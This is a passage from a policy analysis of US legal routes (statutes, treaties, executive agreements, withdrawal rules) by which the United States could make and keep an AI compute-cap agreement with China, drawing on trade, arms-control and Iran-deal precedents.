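Members of Congress would want oversight powers in exchange for an expedited procedure. Under the 2015 trade law, they could read classified negotiating documents, and either house could withdraw the procedure if the president had failed to consult. The authority expired after three years unless the president requested a three-year extension, which either house could refuse. An AI version would probably need all these provisions and its own negotiating objectives, such as inspections that American intelligence agencies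 considered adequate and a requirement that the cap bind China on the same day as the United States.

Chips would be the hardest subject. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill to restrict exports of advanced AI chips to China and other adversaries. The bill would require the government to give Congress 30 days' notice before licensing chips such as Nvidia's H200, and would bar it from licensing the most powerful chips (Khawam 2026, *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*). China might well ask for easier access to chips in return for accepting a cap. Members who voted for the bill would probably insist on an objective that ruled this out.

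Members of Congress should also insist on a vote to approve the agreement, rather than a right to object. The AI OVERWATCH Act copies the rules for arms sales, under which Congress can block a sale by passing a joint resolution. The president can veto the resolution, so opponents usually need two-thirds of both houses. According to Khawam, members have introduced about 300 such resolutions in 50 years, and none has stopped a sale.

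### Whether a statute can replace a treaty

The Constitution provides for treaties approved by the Senate but does not specify whether Congress may instead approve an international agreement by majority vote. Lawyers argued about this in the 1940s and again in the 1990s, after Congress approved NAFTA by statute.

Bruce Ackerman and David Golove (1995), in *Is NAFTA Constitutional?*, accept that the Senate once had the sole right to approve important agreements, but argue that it lost this right in the 1940s. The Senate had kept the United States out of the League of Nations after the First World War, and many Americans feared that it would undermine the next peace settlement too. In 1945 the House passed a constitutional amendment to let majorities of both houses approve treaties. The Senate never adopted it, but that year it joined the House in approving US membership of the International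 Monetary Fund and the World Bank by statute. Ackerman and Golove conclude that voters and politicians had in effect changed the Constitution without formally amending it, and that presidents may now choose either route for any subject.

Laurence Tribe replied the same year in *Taking Text and Structure Seriously* that the Constitution has an amendment procedure, which nobody had completed. The two-thirds rule protects the states, each of which has two senators whatever its population, and it protects them very little if a president who lacks the votes in the Senate can go to the House instead. This is a strong argument from the text, but it requires a line between treaties and lesser agreements, and Tribe did not offer a precise one.

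John Yoo (2001), in *Laws as Treaties?*, argues that an agreement's subject determines whether it needs a statute or a treaty. Because the Constitution gives Congress power over commerce, a trade agreement needs a statute, and approving it as a treaty would exclude the House from a decision within its powers. Yoo thinks treaties remain necessary where an agreement goes beyond Congress's powers or where Congress shares them with the president, as in arms control. Presidential practice has mostly matched this division.

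Oona Hathaway (2008) thinks the division between treaties and agreements approved by statute is largely a historical accident. In *Treaties' End* she traces part of it to the 1950s, when senators who feared that human rights treaties would undermine racial segregation fought to limit the treaty power. She would use statutes for nearly all international agreements because they involve the House, can change domestic law at once and, in her view, make more reliable commitments.

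American courts are unlikely to decide whether an agreement must go to the Senate as a treaty. When a group of manufacturers and unions argued that NAFTA was void because the Senate had never approved it as a treaty, a federal appeals court dismissed the case in 2001 as a political question, meaning one for Congress and the president to decide. In practice, senators themselves insist that some agreements come to them as treaties. In 2002 Joe Biden and Jesse Helms, the senior Democrat and Republican on the Foreign Relations Committee, told the Bush administration that it had to submit its new nuclear arms agreement with Russia to the Senate as a treaty, and the administration did so. In its resolution approving New START, the Senate declared that further agreements of that kind may be made only as treaties.

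Parts of an AI agreement would fall on each side of Yoo's line. A cap on what companies train regulates commerce, and Congress could pass one without any international agreement. A promise about what the armed forces may build looks like arms control. If senators objected to approving the whole package by statute, the president could split it, sending the military promises to the Senate as a short treaty and the rest to both houses. But then the United States would have to win approval twice, and China would want to know what would happen if one part failed.

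### Arms limits and the act of 1961

Section 33 of the Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961 restricts how the United States can enter arms agreements. The current text, in the U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, prohibits any action under a statute if it would oblige the United States to limit its armed forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner", unless the Senate approves it as a treaty or Congress authorises it in further legislation. The original covered any limit, and Congress added the words "militarily significant" in 1994. Congress has therefore accepted since 1961 that a statute can authorise an arms control agreement, despite the Senate's later declarations. A president relying on constitutional powers alone might argue that the section does not apply, because it restricts only what the government does under a statute.

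In 1972 Richard Nixon sent both houses of Congress the SALT I Interim Agreement, which froze the number of American and Soviet ballistic missile launchers for five years. Congress approved it by joint resolution about four months after it was signed. Senator Henry Jackson added to the resolution a request that no future treaty leave the United States with fewer intercontinental strategic forces than the Soviet Union.

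It is unclear whether a limit on training compute would fall under section 33. On a narrow reading, armaments are weapons, and a data centre is not a weapon even if the armed forces rent time in it. Another section of the act, on what agencies must report to the State Department, offers some support for this reading. It lists armaments separately from "technology with potential military application", which suggests that Congress saw a difference. A cap that applied only to companies would also leave the armed forces free to train any model they liked.

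The broad reading starts from the act's definition of arms control, which covers "armed forces and armaments of all kinds". Frontier models can already break into computer systems, so a government that gave up stronger ones would be giving up a military capability. On this reading, the effect on American power matters much more than whether a private company owns the chips.

Whether section 33 applies probably depends on whether the cap binds the military. The MIRI draft does not exempt it, so the Pentagon could not train a large model of its own, which would be hard to call militarily insignificant. A cap on commercial training alone would probably fall outside the section. A president who wanted to avoid the argument could ask Congress for a statute, which would satisfy section 33 either way.

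### One statute for approval and enforcement

The strongest practical argument for this route is that Congress can approve the agreement and pass the implementing legislation in a single bill, as it did for the USMCA. This avoids a gap between approval and implementation like the one that followed ratification of the Chemical Weapons Convention. For an AI agreement, one bill could approve the text, require companies to report their training runs, admit and fund the inspectors, and set the penalties.

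The same bill could delay American obligations until China was ready to comply with its own. Before the USMCA could enter into force, the president had to notify Congress, at least 30 days ahead, that Mexico and Canada had taken the measures needed to comply. A similar clause would address the fear that the United States might begin observing a cap months before China did.

Congress could build on three frontier AI bills, none of them law, that would create some of the powers an agreement needs. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Commerce already licenses chip exports, so the officials tracking chips and those checking training runs could work in the same department.

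The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what a compute cap requires. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced the plan on 19 November, and a discussion draft followed within about two weeks. It is the only bipartisan bill of the three, with one Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy. The draft would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the Commerce Department, require companies to keep to limits on how fast capabilities grow or on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is such an input, so the Center could impose an agreed cap. The draft would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could collect much of the information that a foreign partner would want to verify.

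Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence before a company releases an advanced model. That would suit an agreement on releases but would be less useful for a cap on training, because a company would already have built the model when it applied. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would give an agreement a regulator and a power to block models, but it sets no binding federal safety standards, so Congress would still have to enact the cap.

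None of the three would override stronger state laws. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would have let Washington block unsafe models but also overridden state AI laws. An agreement does not require overriding state laws, because a state cap stricter than the agreed one would not put the United States in breach.

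Under the SAFE draft, the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt development almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the draft's biggest problem. An agreement that relied on the delayed measures would have to wait for them unless Congress brought the date forward.

Congress could also add a clause to any of these bills authorising the president in advance to agree on the same limits with other countries. The president could then bind the United States to a cap within those limits by signing an agreement. Without such a clause, the regulator might be able to cap training at home while the president still lacked Congress's authority to promise China that the cap would stay.

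## Commitments made by the US president alone

A president can make promises to other governments without a vote in Congress. A sole executive agreement is binding but must rest on powers that the Constitution gives the president directly, while a non-binding instrument carries only a political promise. Both can take effect on the day the president signs them, but neither is likely to create new duties for American companies by itself, so their usefulness for AI depends heavily on powers that Congress has already granted.

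### Agreements that rest on the president's own powers

The Supreme Court upheld an agreement of this kind in *United States v. Belmont* (1937). Franklin Roosevelt had recognised the Soviet government in 1933, and as part of the settlement the Soviets gave the United States their claims to money that nationalised Russian companies held in America. August Belmont's bank in New York held some of it, and lower courts refused to order payment because New York did not accept the confiscation behind the claim. The Supreme Court ruled that Roosevelt had not needed the Senate's consent and that the agreement overrode New York's policy. It reached the same result in *United States v. Pink* (1942), which concerned the assets of a Russian insurance company.

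Both cases set the federal government against a state. The Court therefore did not directly address how the Constitution divides this power between the president and Congress, as the Congressional Research Service's *Congress and the Scope of the President's Article II Foreign Policy Authorities* (2025) points out.

To free the American hostages in Tehran, Jimmy Carter agreed to move American companies' claims against Iran from US courts to an international tribunal. Ronald Reagan then suspended the lawsuits, and Dames & Moore, an engineering company with a claim of about $3.4 million, challenged his order. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Supreme Court found that no statute specifically authorised the suspension, but upheld it because presidents had long settled such claims and Congress had accepted the practice.

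The Court has since described the power to settle claims as "narrow and strictly limited", in its *Medellín* ruling of 2008.

### Why the limits are disputed

The Constitution does not mention executive agreements, and courts seldom rule on them, often because they find that nobody has the right to sue or that the question is political. When they do, they usually start from a scale that Justice Robert Jackson proposed in 1952, when the Court struck down Harry Truman's seizure of steel mills during the Korean War. A president's power is strongest when Congress has authorised the action and weakest when Congress has forbidden it. If Congress has been silent, the president acts in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight", where the result depends a good deal on events.

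In that zone, a long practice that Congress knows about and does not resist can count as consent. Members of Congress therefore have a reason to object early to a doubtful agreement, since a later president may cite their silence as evidence of consent.

Commerce is the most doubtful subject for a sole executive agreement, because the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate it. Partly for that reason, a federal appeals court refused in 1953 to enforce an agreement meant to prevent foreign potatoes from being sold as food in the United States. The precedent is weaker than it looks because the government had also ignored a procedure that Congress had set for harmful food imports, and the court could have decided the case on that ground alone.

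The president could probably promise, on constitutional authority alone, to warn China of a serious AI accident or to keep the armed forces from using AI in certain ways. The president's authority to promise a cap on private training runs is much more doubtful. Most commentators, according to Bradley and colleagues, think sole executive agreements must relate to one of the president's independent powers, and none of those powers clearly covers what a company does in its own data centre.

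### Promises with no approval step

Presidents can avoid most of this dispute by making the promise non-binding. The executive branch maintains that it can do so on almost any subject, and no part of Congress has to agree. Agencies need State Department clearance before making binding agreements, but not before making non-binding ones.

Bradley and colleagues built two databases that together contain more than 3,000 non-binding agreements. They found that most of the consequential agreements of the three administrations before 2023 were non-binding. Governments often keep these promises for the same reasons they keep binding ones, because they want to be trusted and want the other side to keep its promises too. But a government can usually end a non-binding agreement at once, without legal penalty.

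A president can also collect voluntary promises from companies. Around 1970 the State Department persuaded foreign steel producers to limit their shipments to the United States, on the understanding that the US government would not impose quotas. A consumer group sued, and in 1974 a federal appeals court upheld the arrangement because nobody could enforce it. The dissenting judge thought enforceability should not decide the case, since both sides had made specific promises and expected each other to keep them.

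The White House could ask the few American companies that can afford the largest AI training runs to sign letters promising to stay under a cap agreed with China. The letters might take only a few weeks to arrange, but a company that exceeded the cap would not be breaking the law.

### What the president must report

Congress has a right to hear about many of these commitments, though not to approve them. It passed the Case-Zablocki Act in 1972 after discovering military arrangements that earlier administrations had kept from it. The Act originally covered only binding agreements and gave the State Department 60 days after entry into force to report them. Congress widened it in December 2022, with effect from September 2023. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) and GAO's *International Commitments* (2026), an audit by the Government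 Accountability Office, set out the current rules:

- Each month the State Department must send congressional leaders and the two foreign affairs committees the text of every binding agreement and every "qualifying" non-binding instrument finalised in the month before. It must report each one again when it takes effect.
- A non-binding instrument qualifies if it could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact on US foreign policy, or if the chair or senior minority member of either committee writes to the Secretary of State about it.
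- The department must describe in detail the legal authority for each commitment, and any new law or regulation that it expects to need to carry the commitment out.
- It must publish most of the texts, with the legal authority, within 120 days of their taking effect.

The power to request a text in writing has some use. In April 2025 the senior Democrat on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee invoked it to request the arrangement under which El Salvador was detaining people whom the United States had removed, and the State Department sent the text in its report for May.

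The largest gap is an exemption for non-binding instruments made under the authorities of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies. The Defense Department identified more than 6,000 non-binding agreements when scholars sued for its records (Nixon 2026, *Congress Can't Police the Foreign Deals It Doesn't Know About*). The State Department reported 88 qualifying instruments from the whole government in the first 18 months of the new rules. The two figures cover different periods, but they suggest that Congress sees a small part of the total.

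The understanding on human involvement in military operations that Trump and Xi reached in November could be exempt from reporting if the administration treats it as a defence matter. Otherwise, the State Department should report it by the end of December. The understanding may also never have been written down. The Act requires officials to put binding oral agreements in writing, but not non-binding ones.

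### What the filings show

The State Department reported 311 agreements and instruments to Congress between October 2023 and March 2025. The Government Accountability Office counted 90 that were reported late, of which 68 were binding agreements and 22 were non-binding instruments. The late ones arrived on average more than two monthly reports behind schedule, and Congress learned of one agreement about five months after officials had concluded it. The department also missed the publication deadline about half the time.

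Hollis (2026) argues in *GAO Goes After State (Again) for Treaty Practice* that things have become worse since the audit period ended. Hollis, who once worked in the State Department's treaty office, points to a lawsuit over agreements on deportation, defence partnerships and trade that the Trump administration had neither published nor explained. The department has since published at least some of its backlog, and by late September its statements of legal authority ran up to July 2026.

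Those statements contain little information, because the department has used the same words for every non-binding instrument, citing the president's authority under Article II of the Constitution to represent the nation in foreign affairs. It did so for the Islamabad memorandum of June 2026, which was supposed to end a war with Iran, and for a multilateral Political Understanding on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. GAO objected that such a blanket statement omits the specific provisions officials relied on.

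Trump set up the Board of Peace as an alternative to the United Nations, and the United States joined it by a binding agreement. In its filing on the agreement, the State Department cited no treaty or statute, only the president's power over the "conduct of foreign relations". A president could cite the same power to join an international body that monitors AI training. But the Constitution does not explicitly mention this power, courts have not defined its limits, and Congress would still control the funding.

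Nixon wants Congress to automatically freeze funding for any agreement that the State Department reports late. Congress has cut off such funding twice, in the late 1980s and again from 2005 to 2007, but each time the money became available as soon as the report arrived. Nixon also wants more laws that delay a commitment for a set period after Congress receives it. Such a law already covers nuclear deals with Iran.

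### Trade deals of uncertain legal basis

Since 2020, presidents have made a series of trade deals that Congress neither authorised nor approved beforehand. The Congressional Research Service calls them "hybrid" agreements because they seem to rest partly on the president's own powers and partly on powers that Congress has given trade officials and agencies for other purposes.

A March 2023 deal with Japan shows why presidents like sole executive agreements. Under a 2022 law, buyers of electric cars could get a tax credit only if enough of the minerals in the battery came from the United States or from countries with which it had a free trade agreement. Japan had no such agreement. The Biden administration signed a short agreement with Japan on critical minerals and then treated it as a free trade agreement. In a December 2022 letter, members of Congress had already complained that using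 sole executive agreements on broad trade matters interfered with their authority. After the administration signed a trade agreement with Taiwan in June 2023, Congress passed a law approving it and setting conditions for any further agreement.

Trump's 2025 deals with the United Kingdom and the European Union went further because they covered tariff rates. Some of those rates depended on duties Trump had imposed under an emergency-powers statute, and the Supreme Court removed that legal basis less than a year later.

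A hybrid AI deal could work like the Japanese one. The president would promise China something that a statute already allows the government to do, such as approving or refusing particular chip exports, and the Commerce Department would carry it out by regulation.

### What a president could deliver at home without a new law

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the firmest of the older laws. It lets the Commerce Department decide who abroad may receive advanced chips, and it covers foreign-made goods with enough American content. The department can change its rules quickly. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China in return for a 25% payment to the government. By mid-January the department had replaced a near-ban on such sales with case-by-case review, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs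 on Semiconductor Chips* (2026).

A president could use this power to reward China for accepting a cap or to keep chips from countries that refused one. The law also treats showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, so the department could use licenses to control what Chinese inspectors saw. The department cannot use the law to stop an American company from training a model in Texas on chips it already owns.

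The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the president powers over domestic companies. It lets the president put defence orders ahead of other customers' orders, direct materials and facilities to defence needs, and demand information from industry. In October 2023 Joe Biden used it to require companies to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the ceiling in the MIRI draft. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, on his first day back in office. No court had ruled on the requirement by then, but demanding reports is a fairly natural use of a power to gather information.

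A cap would be a much less natural use of the Act. Congress wrote it mainly to increase industrial output for defence, and put limits on using it to control ordinary civilian markets. One provision might help with a voluntary cap. Competitors who agree to limit what they build risk breaking antitrust law, but the Act gives them a legal defence if they make the agreement under government supervision and for national defence purposes. Congress renews most of the Act's other powers for only a few years at a time.

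The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president block or prohibit transactions involving foreign property after declaring an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. This could cover renting computing power to Chinese companies, but it would not easily cover a training run by an American company using American money and chips. The act also exempts "informational materials", and a developer might argue that a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, are exempt.

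| Duty in an AI agreement | Power the president could use | Legal footing |
|---|---|---|
| Warning other governments of accidents | Constitutional power over diplomacy | Firm |
| Limits on the armed forces' use of AI | Command of the armed forces | Firm for orders; disputed for a binding promise to limit arms |
| Limits on chip exports | Export Control Reform Act | Firm |
| Reports on large training runs | Defense Production Act | Plausible |
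| Limits on renting computing power to foreign companies | Emergency powers | Plausible |
| A cap on training by American companies at home | Defense Production Act or emergency powers, read broadly | Weak |
| Foreign inspectors in a private data centre | The owner's consent | No clear power to compel |

### What the tariff ruling implies

On 20 February 2026, in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, the Supreme Court held that the 1977 emergency statute does not authorise tariffs. The statute allows the president to "regulate" imports in an emergency, and the administration had argued that this includes imposing tariffs. The Court contrasted this wording with that of a 1962 trade law that it read as authorising duties.

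The ruling makes it risky for a president to claim a major power from a general word in a statute. A president who ordered companies to stop training large models, citing a power to "allocate" facilities for defence, would be asking judges to accept a similar reading. Truman's seizure of the steel mills failed because no statute authorized it, even though the country was at war.

The tariff ruling has less effect on the ordinary uses of emergency powers. The 1977 statute expressly allows the president to prohibit transactions involving foreign property, so a ban on selling computing power to Chinese companies would probably survive. The statute also requires a foreign interest, which is an obstacle to using it for a purely American training run. That requirement predates the tariff case.

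A president might still hope to gain time before a court rules. Trump began imposing tariffs under the statute in February 2025 and kept them for about a year until the Court's decision. Executive Functions' *The Iran Deal in the Context of the President's Astonishing Foreign Affairs Powers* notes that the tariffs had a huge global effect in that time and that Trump continued many of them under other laws.

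A legally doubtful cap on AI training would be harder to sustain than the 25% payment on H200 chips. The Congressional Research Service finds it debatable whether that payment is lawful, since the export-control law forbids charging fees in connection with licences. But chip companies have little reason to sue, because they might lose the sales if they won. A developer ordered to abandon an expensive training run would have strong reason to sue, and a judge could suspend the order within days.

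### The Iran nuclear deal of 2015

Barack Obama's nuclear deal with Iran, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, is the best-known attempt to make a major international deal on a president's authority alone. Iran accepted international inspections and tight limits on uranium enrichment, and the United States and other powers lifted sanctions in return. The text was non-binding. Obama could lift the US sanctions on his own because Congress had written the sanctions laws to let the president waive them.

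Negotiators needed about 20 months of intensive talks to reach the Iran nuclear deal in July 2015. Avoiding a treaty vote saved time after the text was agreed, and very probably saved the deal itself, but it did not shorten the talks.

In May 2015 Congress gave itself a limited say over agreements concerning Iran's nuclear programme by passing the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act (INARA), by 98 to 1 in the Senate and 400 to 25 in the House. The law requires the president to send Congress any such agreement within five days, whether or not it is binding. The president can't lift sanctions that Congress has imposed until a review period, normally 30 days, has passed. During that time Congress can pass a resolution to block the relief, but the president can veto it. Senator Bob Corker, one of the law's main architects, boasted that it took "power back from the president" (Jonas and Davidson,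 2025).

Congress regained little control over the Iran nuclear deal. In September 2015 the House voted 269 to 162 against approving it. In the Senate, 58 senators voted to end debate on a resolution against the deal, two short of the 60 needed, so the resolution never reached President Obama. The deal went ahead with 42 senators on his side, far fewer than the two-thirds majority a treaty would have needed.

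In March 2015, during the nuclear talks with Iran, 47 Republican senators published a letter warning Iran's leaders that the next president could revoke a deal that Congress had not approved "with the stroke of a pen". In May 2018, less than two and a half years after the sanctions relief began, Trump announced that the United States was leaving the deal and brought the sanctions back. Iran began to exceed the deal's limits on its nuclear programme the following year. Joe Biden later tried to restore the deal but failed.

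The lack of a Senate vote was only part of the reason the deal collapsed. No Republican senator had voted for it, so hardly anyone in Trump's own party had a reason to defend it. But Trump also left the INF Treaty, which the Senate had approved. And Obama had no realistic way to win two-thirds of the Senate, so the alternative to a fragile deal was probably no deal.

### The Islamabad memorandum of 2026

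The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. On 17 June Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a 14-point memorandum declaring the war over, opening the Strait of Hormuz to commercial ships and allowing 60 days to negotiate a final settlement. The White House sent the text to Congress the next day, according to Dawn's *The 'Islamabad MoU' raising hopes for peace in Mideast* (2026). On 22 June, five days after the signing, the Treasury granted the first sanctions relief, a licence for sales of Iranian oil.

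That speed probably depended on bypassing INARA. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that favours pressure on Iran, argued that the law barred such sanctions relief for 30 days after the text reached Congress. FDD Action (2026) reported that Vice President JD Vance said the administration was confident it could lift the sanctions temporarily without Congress's approval, relying on an unpublished Justice Department opinion. Just Security supports repealing INARA but agreed that the law covered the memorandum. In any case, Congress was very unlikely to have the votes to override a veto.

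It was also unclear whether the text was binding. Lawyers disagreed because it did not use the wording that US officials normally use to settle that question. Some of its promises went beyond what a president can deliver alone. It envisaged ending seemingly all US sanctions and a $300 billion reconstruction plan, and the law firm Gibson Dunn (2026) warned clients that parts of this would need congressional review or new statutes.

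The memorandum broke down within three weeks. Geo News' *Why has the Iran-US ceasefire memorandum frayed?* (2026) traces much of the trouble to one clause, under which Iran would "make arrangements" for ships to pass safely through the strait. Iran took this as recognition of its right to manage the waterway, but the United States did not. After projectiles hit three tankers, the Treasury revoked the oil licence on 7 July. Trump declared the memorandum "over" the next day, as Pamuk, Erkoyun and Gumrukcu (2026) reported in *Trump says interim accord with Iran to end war is "over"*. The memorandum expired on 17 August, and in September Iran said efforts to revive it were under way.

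Months of committee hearings might have exposed the two readings of that clause before anyone relied on it, although a vote in Congress would not have settled who controls the Strait of Hormuz. A hurried AI agreement could easily fail in the same way, for example if the two governments disagreed about whether several linked training runs counted as one.

### Days to make, days to drop

The main advantage of acting alone is speed. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the memorandum creating their hotline on 20 June 1963, and it took effect that day. In September 1991 George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw and destroy thousands of short-range nuclear weapons. Mikhail Gorbachev announced matching steps eight days later, and neither leader signed an agreement. If the threat from AI grew suddenly, even the fastest procedure in Congress would seem slow by comparison.

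Another advantage is flexibility. Two presidents who had set a compute threshold by signature could change it the same way, without asking any legislature to reconsider it. They could also try an arrangement for six months and drop the parts that didn't work.

These successes mostly concerned things the governments themselves controlled. Bush could order the army to bring its warheads home, but American companies train their models in data centres the government does not own, and existing statutes would give a president only part of the control that a cap requires.

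A successor can also undo such a commitment as quickly as the president made it. Executive Functions describes a foreign policy that reverses from one president to the next, and cites the Paris climate agreement, which Obama also joined without a vote in Congress, as another example. Trump's term ends in January 2029, so if he signed an AI agreement with China this month, China could count on his support for about two years at most, and the Islamabad memorandum suggests it might get less.

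When deciding what to offer, Chinese negotiators would presumably consider that the next US president could quickly withdraw a commitment made by the president alone. They would be unwise to dismantle a chip factory in return for such a commitment, but they might well agree to exchange test results, or to admit inspectors for as long as American chip licences continued, because China could stop as soon as the United States did.

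## How the United States leaves and rejoins agreements

A president needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate to join a treaty, but in practice can leave one by sending a letter. The Constitution sets out how the United States makes treaties but contains no rule for ending them, and presidents have withdrawn on their own authority.

International law governs when a country may leave a treaty, while the country's own law determines who decides. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a country may leave if the treaty's terms allow it, if all the parties agree, or in response to events such as another party's serious breach. *Exiting Congressional-Executive Agreements* (Bradley, 2018) cites the political scientist Barbara Koremenos's estimate that about 70% of modern treaties have a withdrawal clause.

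### Leaving a treaty that the Senate approved

The United States first ended treaties in 1798, when Congress passed a law on the eve of war with France declaring that four treaties with the French no longer bound the country. For the next hundred years, presidents usually obtained approval from Congress or the Senate when they left a treaty, sometimes after the fact. William McKinley may have been the first president to act alone, when he ended parts of a commercial treaty with Switzerland in 1899. Acting alone became normal under Franklin Roosevelt, and presidents have since left dozens of treaties this way, mostly without controversy.

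*Goldwater v. Carter* (1979) was the Supreme Court's best chance to rule on whether a president can withdraw from a treaty without Congress's approval. In December 1978, having decided to recognise the government in Beijing, Jimmy Carter announced that the United States would end its defence treaty with Taiwan. The Senate had approved that treaty, which allowed either side to leave on a year's notice. Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued. An appeals court upheld Carter's decision, but less than three weeks before the treaty ended, the Supreme Court threw out that judgment and ordered the case dismissed without deciding that question.

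The justices did not agree on why. Four thought the dispute was a political question, which courts should not decide. Lewis Powell thought courts could decide it, but only once Congress had formally opposed the president, which it had not done. The ruling therefore left Carter's exit in place without establishing that it was lawful.

Thirty-two members of the House brought another lawsuit after George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty with Russia. A federal judge dismissed it in 2002 because the question was political and the members had not suffered the concrete personal injury needed for standing to sue.

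Most lawyers now accept that presidents can withdraw from treaties on their own. The *Restatement (Fourth) of Foreign Relations Law*, a 2018 summary of the law by the American Law Institute, is not binding, but judges often consult it. *Legal and Practical Implications of the U.S. Withdrawal*, a Just Security article by law professor Jean Galbraith and former US climate negotiator Sue Biniaz, explains the Restatement's position that the president may leave a Senate-approved treaty if international law permits the exit and neither the Senate's resolution of consent nor an act of Congress has limited the president's power to do so. The Justice Department was more emphatic in a 2018 memorandum, which Bradley quotes on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, saying "there can no longer be serious doubt" about the power.

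Bradley, who helped write the *Restatement*, relies heavily on past practice. The Senate knows how presidents use withdrawal clauses, and it keeps consenting to treaties that contain them. He also points out that the Constitution does not always require the same procedure for starting something and stopping it. For example, the Senate must confirm many senior officials, but the president can usually dismiss them without its consent. The founders made treaties hard to join partly because they feared foreign entanglements, but that does not mean they wanted treaties to be hard to leave.

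His most practical argument is that a president can react to a partner's breach faster than Congress can, and that a threat to leave is more credible if it does not depend on a vote. If inspectors found a secret training run in China, for example, a president who needed 67 Senate votes to withdraw from an AI agreement would have much less leverage over Beijing.

Against the mainstream view, Harold Koh, a former legal adviser to the State Department, argues in *Presidential Power to Terminate International Agreements* (2018) that the Constitution gives the president no general power to leave every kind of agreement, whatever its subject. He proposes a "mirror principle": except in unusual circumstances, leaving an agreement should require as much participation by Congress as joining it did. Under this principle, a president could withdraw from a sole executive agreement without Congress but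 would need the approval of Congress or two-thirds of the Senate to leave a Senate treaty. Koh finds some support in *Goldwater*, where four justices observed that different treaties might call for different ways of ending them.

Koh's principle would make a Senate vote much more valuable to a foreign partner. But no court has adopted it, and it does not fit well with a century of presidential practice, so China would be unwise to rely on it.

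### The exit from the UN climate convention

On 7 January 2026, President Trump directed the United States to leave the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change, in a memorandum that covered 66 international bodies and agreements. The Senate had approved the convention without opposition in October 1992, and no country had ever left it.

The memorandum did not itself end American membership. It defined withdrawal from UN bodies as ending participation or funding, so Galbraith and Biniaz noted that it did not precisely commit the government to a formal exit. The government gave formal notice on 27 February 2026, but the United States is still a party because the exit takes effect on 27 February 2027, according to the United Nations' official notification, *United States of America* (2026).

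The United States has not behaved much like a party to the UN climate convention. In 2025 it sent no delegation to the annual conference, stopped paying its contributions and did not submit a compulsory emissions report, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026).

Nobody appears to have sued over the exit by early December 2026. The most likely plaintiff was the Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group that called the exit illegal and in January was considering a lawsuit, according to Inside Climate News' *As the Trump Administration Withdraws From Climate Treaties*. The group had sued the State Department over the convention during Trump's first term because two reports were overdue, and a federal court twice found that it lacked standing, according to the Climate Litigation Database.

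Anyone else would also struggle to establish standing. In *Trump erased the Senate's 1992 vote on a climate treaty* (Schonhardt, 2026), Koh said that climate change harms everybody, which makes it hard for one person to claim an unusual injury. A state could point to flood damage, but it would struggle to trace that damage to the exit because the convention does not require the United States to cut emissions by a specific amount. Bradley expected that even a plaintiff with standing would lose, because judges would either dismiss the case as a political question or side with Trump.

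The US withdrawal from the climate convention has become an issue in a case over a New York law that makes energy producers pay for climate damage. The Justice Department is trying to have the law struck down, arguing that it interferes with American foreign policy. New York replied that the government could hardly claim a conflict with a policy of cutting emissions after abandoning the convention. In April the administration argued the opposite, that leaving strengthened its case (Clark (2026), in *DOJ: Treaty withdrawal bolsters case against NY climate law*). California might face the same argument if it kept a compute cap in state law after the United States had left an AI agreement.

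### Whether a later president could rejoin

Under the convention, a country becomes a party 90 days after it deposits the formal document for joining. If a president took office on 20 January 2029 and deposited that document the same day, the United States would rejoin on 20 April, after almost 26 months outside the convention. American lawyers disagree about whether the Senate would have to vote again first.

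Galbraith (2020), in *Rejoining Treaties*, argues that the Senate's original consent usually survives a withdrawal, so a later president can rely on it to rejoin. She and Biniaz apply this argument to the climate convention. Nevitt and Patel (2026) also support the idea in *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?*, noting that the Senate's 1992 resolution sets no time limit and does not confine the United States to a single, unbroken period of membership. Another argument, based on fairness, is that if one president may undo a Senate-approved commitment without asking the Senate, the next should be able to restore it in the same way.

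Joanna Depledge, who studies climate negotiations at Cambridge, thinks the United States could not rejoin the convention, because the Senate would have to approve it again. DT Vollmer, a Canadian climate lawyer, is a little less certain, warning in SEEC's *US Will Stand Alone Outside World's Climate Treaty* that rejoining may be extremely difficult without a two-thirds majority. Probably the best argument for requiring a new vote is that the Senate consented to a single ratification, which George H. W. Bush completed in 1992. Senators voting that year are unlikely to have expected a different president to use their resolution to rejoin 37 years later, after a formal exit.

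Oona Hathaway told Carbon Brief that the United States has precedents for rejoining agreements without a new vote. Gerald Ford's administration withdrew from the International Labour Organization in 1975, and Carter's rejoined in 1980. The United States has also left and rejoined UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, more than once. These cases suggest that an authorisation can remain valid after the United States leaves. However, they give Galbraith's argument only limited support, because Congress had authorised membership of both organisations by joint resolution, not by a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

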